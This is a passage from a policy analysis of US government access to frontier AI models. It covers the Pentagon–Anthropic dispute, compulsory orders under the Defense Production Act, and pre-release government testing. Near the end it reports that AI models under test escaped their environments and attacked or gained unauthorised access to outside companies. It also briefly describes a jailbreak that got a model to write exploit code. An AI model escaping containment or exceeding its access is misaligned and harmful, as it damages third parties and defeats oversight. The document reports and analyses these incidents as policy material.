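Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. This complaint is weaker evidence of a veto, because Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the government identified no attempt to stop it.

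Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or a threat to people's rights. It trained and tested Claude, so it has good reason to know where the model fails. A buyer that disagrees can go elsewhere, and Hegseth himself had said the department had many other vendors. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions applied only to its own product and gave it no power over how the military used other companies' products.

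The company can also argue that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Government lawyers are usually the first to interpret the law, and their opinion on a classified programme may stay secret for years. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can revise it. A supplier can refuse before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterwards.

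A supplier's refusal gives it more power when the buyer has fewer alternatives. If Claude were the only model capable of an important military task, Anthropic's exceptions would partly determine military policy, and the Pentagon's objection would be very strong. If several suppliers are capable, the main burden on the department is the time and money needed to switch. The six-month phase-out suggests that this burden was substantial but manageable. The argument from accountability therefore gives the department good grounds to end the contract and replace Claude, but it doesn't justify making an aircraft manufacturer stop using Claude for its brochures.

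### The terms other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use within hours of the ban, and later published some of the wording. The agreement lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is narrower than Anthropic's exception because it prohibits only what another rule already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy.

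After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause in early March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition also covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which addresses much of Anthropic's concern about gaps in the law. Because of the word "intentionally", it is still debatable whether the clause applies when an agency collects Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target.

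OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gives it more technical control over its models than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and security-cleared employees are involved. Amodei dismissed that software as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, but OpenAI can at least change it. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a supplier could interfere with a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

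Other suppliers also accepted broad terms. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems in February. According to press reports in April, Google's classified agreement allows any lawful government purpose and gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. It reportedly includes a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That statement may influence how officials use the models, but Google would find it hard to enforce.

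These agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because the department could get frontier models without accepting Anthropic's exceptions. They also show that the department would accept some written limits on surveillance and weapons. The two sides were therefore closer than their public statements suggested, which may be why Michael thought they had nearly reached a deal.

### Exclusion as a penalty

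The dispute was over permitted uses, not money. The department wanted broader permission to use a product it was already buying, and when Anthropic refused, the department punished the company by closing off other sales.

The threat was powerful because so many companies work for the military. Losing the Pentagon agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. By its own estimate, the full set of measures would have cost it at least ten times as much in 2026 alone, mostly because other customers would have left. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. To protect its unrelated business, a supplier in that position might accept terms it considers unsafe.

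Lin's injunction limited the penalty, and civilian agencies kept buying from Anthropic. GSA announced its 40% discount eight months after removing Claude from USAi. After the ban, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff that it would disable Claude, but by October it was planning its no-bid award.

Parts of the national security establishment also continued to work with Anthropic. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed how the government might use Mythos. The National Security Agency began deploying Mythos around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency is part of the Department of War, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

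## Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

In February 2026, before he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to organise American industry for the Korean War. Later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. A company that receives an order under Title I must generally accept it but may charge what comparable customers pay. The access clause in the 2025 order aimed at a similar result but could have bound only companies that chose to build on federal land.

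### How a rated order works

A rated order is a contract or purchase order that carries a priority rating. The President has delegated authority over these orders, for most industrial goods and services, to the Commerce Department. Commerce has authorised five agencies to place them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024): the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and GSA. GSA, which negotiates the OneGov discounts, could therefore also place compulsory orders.

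Each order must support a programme that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved in writing as necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, to include energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. An AI tool that defends the electricity grid against hackers could qualify, but a chatbot that answers taxpayers' letters probably could not.

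The order must state its rating and a specific delivery date, carry an authorised signature, and include a statement that the regulation applies. Most ratings are "DO", which puts an order ahead of all unrated work. A "DX" order also goes ahead of DO orders. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing and 10 for a DX order, though in an emergency the government can demand an answer within six hours. The supplier has to reschedule work only if it can't meet every customer's delivery date, in which case the unrated customers have to wait.

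Suppliers must pass the rating on to their own suppliers. If the Army placed a rated order for Claude with the reseller Carahsoft, Carahsoft would have to place a rated order with Anthropic, which might have to place one with the cloud company that runs the model. Companies may leave the rating off orders below $125,000 if they can get timely delivery without it.

Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for the results of complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A private customer who has to wait because of an order therefore generally cannot recover damages from the company. This protection removes one practical reason for refusing an order.

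Wilful violation is a crime with a maximum penalty under the Act of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), which the chipmaker SkyWater Technology wrote for its suppliers. The fine would be negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic, but an executive would take the threat of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which SkyWater says could make a supplier stop all other work until it has filled the rated orders.

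### Grounds for rejection and the price rule

A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the supplier does not provide the kind of product or service ordered, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). It must reject an order it cannot fill by the requested date and offer the earliest date it can meet. Commitments to private customers are not a sufficient reason for missing the date.

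A supplier may also reject a rated order for something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the past two years. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research could rely on this ground. If it had sold access to a few banks, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its output, that it had sold. Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order despite any of these grounds for rejection.

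Under section 700.13(a)(2), a supplier may not "discriminate against rated orders in any manner", which includes charging higher prices or "imposing different terms and conditions than for comparable unrated orders". The supplier does not have to give the government a discount, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2024 that rated orders need not get better terms than comparable unrated ones. Congress put a similar ban in section 707 of the Act, one of the few parts that do not expire, so Commerce could not simply waive it.

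The rule covers contract terms as well as prices, whereas the 2025 access clause referred only to market "rates". Commerce can also audit a supplier's books and records to check compliance, a right that the 2025 order did not provide. A developer that holds the government to the same usage policy as comparable customers would still comply with the rule.

### Whether the powers are in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for a time in autumn 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably place new orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

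Congress has since renewed the powers for a few months at a time. Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September 2026 as part of a funding law (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). It moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the Act (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). In early December, agencies could therefore still place rated orders, but that authority would expire within days unless Congress acted again.

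The extension contains no provision on AI. Neither does the main reform bill, H.R. 7688, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it has not become law. It would renew the Act until September 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That restriction might not protect an AI developer much, because a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

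### Three hypothetical orders

Rated orders work best for standard goods such as steel or semiconductors. An AI developer sells a service it can change, under terms it writes, so the result depends heavily on what the government orders. The table gives the likely results under the default rules, assuming Commerce has not directed otherwise.

| Order | Does the developer already sell it? | Is the usage policy an established term of sale? | What is a comparable order? |
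|---|---|---|---|
| A year's ordinary use of a public model | Yes | Probably, if the developer applies it consistently | One of similar size and length |
| A large block of computing capacity during a shortage | Only if it rents capacity to others | Probably, though payment terms matter more | Either an older contract or a recent sale |
| A version retrained to remove the developer's restrictions | Probably not | Yes, but waiving it would not change the model | None |

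An ordinary order might require a developer to let the Army use a public model for a year to predict which truck parts will run out. The Army would connect through the same API as private companies. Compulsion mainly adds that the developer could not refuse merely because it disliked working for the military. Priority adds less, because the developer can usually serve everyone, though at busy times it would have to answer the Army's requests first.

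A usage policy that every similar customer must accept looks like a regularly established term, so the developer could reject the order if the Army refused the policy. This is less clear for a developer that negotiates, as Anthropic did over its military terms. The government could argue that terms which vary between customers are not "regularly established", and Anthropic could reply that its two remaining exceptions had never varied.

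The comparable order might come from a haulage company that buys the same amount of usage over the same period, or from another agency. OpenAI sells usage to agencies at half the list price, so if it charged the full price for a rated order, the Army could argue that it was paying more than it would have for an ordinary order.

Suppose the Defense Department places a rated order that requires 30,000 chips for 90 days to run a model on satellite images. The developer has 100,000 chips and has promised 90,000 of them to private customers. Because the rated order takes priority, the developer must postpone private work to free another 20,000 chips, and those customers cannot claim damages. The department may not use the rating to get more chips than it needs or to get them sooner than necessary. The developer could ask for authority to place rated orders for extra computers, which would shift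 part of the shortage to other buyers.

A developer that uses its chips only to train its own models could reject the order. A developer that had rented out 10,000 of its 100,000 chips in the past two years would have to offer at least that many. If it had since doubled its fleet, the government could argue for 20,000, because the regulation uses the quantity sold or the share sold, whichever is greater. A developer that makes every customer commit to paying for a full year could probably insist on the same commitment from the department.

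Price would be the hardest question. The order amounts to 64.8 million chip-hours. If long-standing customers pay $2 per chip-hour under contracts signed before the shortage, and new customers pay $5, the order would cost $129.6 million at the older rate or $324 million at the newer one. The regulation does not define "comparable". The developer would point out that the department, like the new customers, is buying during a shortage. The department might answer that its order resembles the older ones in size and length, but that argument is weaker if the older customers got their price by committing before anyone knew chips would become scarce.

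The third order is for a model that the developer has retrained to stop refusing certain military tasks. Most developers have no such product, so they could reject the order on the ground that they do not perform that service. The government's best answer would be that developers do adapt their models for customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But adapting a model with the developer's agreement is quite different from removing limits that the developer insists on keeping.

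If Commerce overrode the rejection, the price rule would not set a price, because no other customer has bought a comparable version. The two sides would probably base the price on the cost of the work plus a margin. Disputes over quality would be just as hard to settle. A court would struggle to decide whether a retrained model performs badly because the task is difficult or because the engineers did not try, whereas an inspector can measure whether a steel plate meets its specification.

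### The threat against Anthropic

Hegseth made his threat without publishing a draft order, so lawyers had to guess what he would demand. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes an order to supply Claude without its contractual restrictions from an order to retrain it, and thinks the first is more likely.

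The government could argue that an order without the restrictions would require nothing new, because the model would have the same weights and abilities and only the contract would change. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them. Under the ordinary rules for rated orders, Anthropic has the better argument, because a seller may refuse an order if the buyer rejects its established terms. The government would need a direction from Commerce to remove that ground for refusal.

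The government could also use a separate power in Title I to allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. A company must accept an allocation order too, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* contains the same ban on charging more. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. But the government has barely used it since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

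The Act also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. The government could argue that a single order for one department is not such control. If the limit did apply, the finding would have been hard to justify for Claude, since xAI and OpenAI were both willing to supply frontier models to the military that month.

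Another dispute is whether the Act can compel a company to supply products it does not ordinarily make. The Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency have taken the view that it can. Baker responds that Congress should have said so clearly if it had intended this. The major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find sweeping powers in ambiguous laws, supports his view. The government can reply that the Act's whole purpose is to let the President direct industry, so compulsion is to be expected. That reply is stronger for orders that put the military first in a queue than for orders to redesign a product.

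In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the Act to require AI developers to report on their training runs, the results of safety tests and who held their model weights. The order relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII and gave the government information about models but no right to use them. Some Republicans nevertheless called it "overreach". The precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but it provides little support for compelling a sale.

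### Forced retraining and free speech

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorises compulsion, than the FBI had under the general procedural law it relied on. But a court might still doubt that a power to obtain products includes a power to make a company undo its own design.

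Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, because it would have compelled a company to redesign its product's safety features. That description fits an order to retrain the model but overstates one that would have changed only the contract.

Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech objection. In training a model, a developer decides what the model will say and what it will refuse to do. If those decisions are editorial, like a newspaper's choice of articles, the First Amendment may prevent the government from dictating them. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

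The government could reply that it wants a tool for internal use. An officer reading a model's analysis of a target would not take it for Anthropic's opinion, and the company could still criticise the order in public. Anthropic's free-speech claim would be stronger for its objection to mass surveillance, which expresses a value more directly, than for its doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons, which are more a judgement about product safety than a message. Neither argument would help Anthropic much against an order that removed only the contractual restrictions and left the model unchanged.

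Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat in a joint statement, and Warren said Congress had not passed the Act to help Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Associated Press reported that some experts considered such a use of the Act unprecedented.

Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend it. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply-chain designation. No court has therefore decided whether the Act can override a developer's usage policy. Baker has observed that potential authority is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result" without being invoked. Anthropic refused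 anyway, but a smaller developer that could not afford the lawsuit might have given in.

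## Early government access to unreleased models for testing

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of Claude, it was giving other parts of the government unreleased models to test. American developers have done this by agreement since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process for the models most capable of hacking. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had just released, and critics began to argue that the process was not really voluntary.

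### How access for testing differs from access for use

An agency buys a model to use it for work, while a testing body wants to find out what the model could do for a dangerous user and whether the developer's safeguards would stop that person. The two tests require different versions of the model. To measure how well a model can break into a bank's network, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse to try. To measure the safeguards, they need the version that the public will get, which they try to trick into helping (known as jailbreaking).

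Anthropic's June 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Evaluators who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about what the underlying model could do without those safeguards.

| | Access for use | Access for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Doing an agency's work | Measuring dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards |
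| People admitted | Any staff the contract covers | A small group of evaluators |
| Safeguards | In place, or loosened by agreement | Often reduced or removed |
| Time | The length of the contract | Usually some weeks before release, with further tests afterwards |
| Price | Set by contract | No market price |

One recent test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI built it with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

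Access to unreleased models, including for testing, has no market rate, and developers do not ordinarily sell versions with the safeguards removed. The developer bears much of the cost of testing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

Delaying a model's release for government testing can cost a developer far more than the computing used in the tests. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in a series it announced in June. At those prices, a hypothetical test using ten billion input tokens and one billion output tokens would cost $80,000. If the model would earn $5 million a day after release, a 30-day delay would postpone $150 million of revenue. The developer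 loses less if it would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway.

### The American agreements

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main civilian testing body in the United States. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had its old name during the events of that summer.

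NIST's AI centre, CAISI, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

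Under these agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had still not released. NIST's announcement does not mention any payment for access or specify whether evaluators ever hold a model's weights or how long they may keep a test version.

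The agreements are voluntary, so a developer could withdraw without breaking the law, though it would lose goodwill. The revoked 2025 order on federal land would have gone further by including a similar commitment in leases.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads only unclassified evaluations, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing reports of its model reviews for the time being, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause left outsiders more dependent on what developers chose to publish about their own models.

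### What British testers receive

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, tests many of the same American models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. They still consider it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

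The institute's access depends on what each developer offers. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let the institute, the US government and private organisations attack the model's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours doing so. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed.

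Early access arrangements can give testers much more than an ordinary customer gets, but no common standard guarantees it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the field has no shared understanding of what counts as "sufficient" access for independent evaluators. A tester who can only send prompts may discover that a safeguard fails, but being able to switch parts of it off can help the tester find out which part failed.

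British access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation, "because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

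The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with Britain before release without defying the White House. The institute had still lost early access for a time, even though neither its own government nor the developers had ended their cooperation with it.

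### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the legal basis for the American process. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, and also directed them to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

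That category is narrower than frontier models in the ordinary sense because it depends only on cyber capability. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

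The 30 days come before the release to partners, not to the public, and the order sets no limit on the partner stage. If a developer gave officials a model on 1 March, its partners might get it on 31 March, and the public might not get it until late April.

The order also requires that the developer's confidential information and intellectual property be protected and that the government's use of the model be restricted. An agency that receives a model to assess it therefore does not automatically get permission to use it in operations. For operational use, a separate provision directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cyber tools that may include covered models. The order sets no price for either kind of access.

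Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This only prevents officials from using that section to create such a system. They can still use powers that Congress gave them in other laws, and they did so within two weeks.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and can also stop a company from sharing it with foreigners at home. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of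 complying. It added on 30 June that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others with access to the report could check the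 results.

Senior Anthropic staff then held talks with the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their concerns. Anthropic trained an additional filter and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day.

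Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick also listed commitments Anthropic had made before the controls ended, including one to look actively for security risks, in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had therefore obtained something that worked like a conditional licence, though no law or order had created one.

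### Government influence over OpenAI's customers

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly in June, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

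OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is softer, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said that the company sends the government a list and gets feedback on it, but that they could not share details of how the White House approved customers.

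On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The restricted stage had lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI had discussed the models with the government for a month before that stage began, so the whole process took about six weeks.

Later in July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. Each company had previously chosen its own partners. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government provides "approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes the official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the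 companies".

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it went through the text with companies at private meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

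The companies taking part include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not identify the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The government has good reason to keep the exact tasks in the NSA's benchmark secret. Developers who knew them could train their models to perform well or badly on them, and a published list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. But the government could still publish the rules on how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners, and how a developer can contest a decision, because publishing those rules would not reveal the tasks.

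### Whether voluntary access became compulsory

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, bases that claim on the sequence of events. The order ruled out a licence, the Commerce Department then forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits it had not wanted. The paper also cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year, which had shown every developer how a dispute with the administration could hurt it.

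Lutnick's use of the word "approve" supports this argument, as does the companies' later response to the White House request about British testers. The request itself had no legal force, but OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons to comply because the government had just shown that it could remove a model from sale within hours.

However, these events show government pressure over releasing models more clearly than compulsion to allow testing. The Center for American Progress writes that the administration was "punishing companies for not complying", but Anthropic is not known to have refused a request to test Fable 5 in the June case. By its own account, it had worked with the government on the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. No developer is publicly known to have declined a test and suffered for it. A company could probably still refuse one, but it could not be confident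 of releasing the model on its own schedule afterwards.

The administration's case for early access is based on cyber risk. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. A few weeks' warning could let a power company fix flaws before criminals can use the same model to find them. A review after release would be too late for that, and would be useless if anyone had already downloaded the model's weights.

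On 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. It later confirmed that the software had targeted three more companies. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which models under test had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to TechCentral.ie. These incidents strengthen the general case for outside scrutiny, but a review in the last month before release might not have prevented them, because they happened during the developers' own tests. Government evaluators would need access much earlier to catch such failures.

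OpenAI accepted the security concern but wrote that such government access should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. It went along with the limits because it thought that was the quickest route to a broad release, and it wanted a "repeatable process" for later models. This suggests that OpenAI felt unable to refuse the request and tried to make the best of it, though it also had its own reason to be cautious, since it described GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity.

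### Who gains from getting a model first

A staged release benefits the public if the first users are defenders. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software that thousands of hospitals use. Giving it first to the software's maker and a few security companies lets them fix the flaws before attackers can use the model to find them.

The same head start has commercial value. A security company on the list could offer clients an audit with the new model three weeks before its rivals. Price rules like those in earlier sections would not help the rivals, because they could not buy the model at any price. OpenAI's executives did not disclose how the White House judged the names on their list, so a rejected company would have had trouble finding out what to change.

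The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to one political party's national committee before an election but not to the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under an unpublished process outsiders could not tell whether it had. A public list of partners, with the reason for each choice, would make favouritism much easier to detect.

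The NSA gains more from early access than any other government agency. It sets the threshold for covered models and helps run the process, and it had already begun deploying an earlier Mythos model in April. An intelligence agency with early access to a model learns which kinds of security flaws the model can find. The agency can then warn the affected companies, or keep quiet and use the flaws against foreign targets. The order asks for restrictions on use, but outsiders cannot check how the framework applies them. CAISI does not have this conflict of interest because it does not conduct hacking operations.

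Early access can also benefit developers. RUSI argues that providing it can act as a "moat" against competitors, because a trusted developer is better placed to win public contracts. But one investor told Axios that investors may value a developer less highly if officials can delay its best products (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In the same article, Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but complains of a "moving target".

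Allied states have the least control over the outcome. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The June controls cut off allied customers overnight, and RUSI expects such episodes to push countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The administration would then have protected an American lead for a few weeks while losing customers and influence abroad. That might be justified for a model with an exceptional new ability to attack computer systems, but it is hard to justify for a jailbreak that older models could match.

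### Proposals to make testing a legal duty

Several of the main participants want Congress to replace the informal process. In June Anthropic called for a legal procedure that would let the government block unsafe releases, provided it was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for strengthening the June order so that the public does not have to take developers' and officials' assurances on faith.

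Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training and releases. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

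Evaluators inside a company could see problems months before an agency received the finished model, which the 30-day preview cannot offer. For example, they might have noticed that a model under test was reaching computers outside its test environment. The wait would slow the use of AI to develop better AI, whereas the preview in the June order mainly gives defenders time to prepare for a new model's hacking abilities.

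David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in December. The accusation has some force because Anthropic can spread the cost of risk assessments and resident evaluators over billions of dollars in sales, while a new competitor cannot, and a government short of expertise might let the largest developers write the tests. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the leading companies may see some advantage in common rules.

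But the plan would also burden those companies heavily. The waiting period would mainly affect developers with much stronger models to hold back, and a law limited to the frontier would exempt most start-ups. The informal process also risks capture, because large developers can negotiate privately with the White House and small ones cannot. A published threshold and a right of appeal would reduce that advantage. The accusation therefore bears more on how to write the law than on whether to have one.

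A deadline for the government's review would matter as much as the duty to submit a model. If the government had 30 days to object and had to give reasons, a developer could plan its launch and challenge a bad decision in court. Without a deadline, an understaffed testing office could delay a release indefinitely by not finishing its work.

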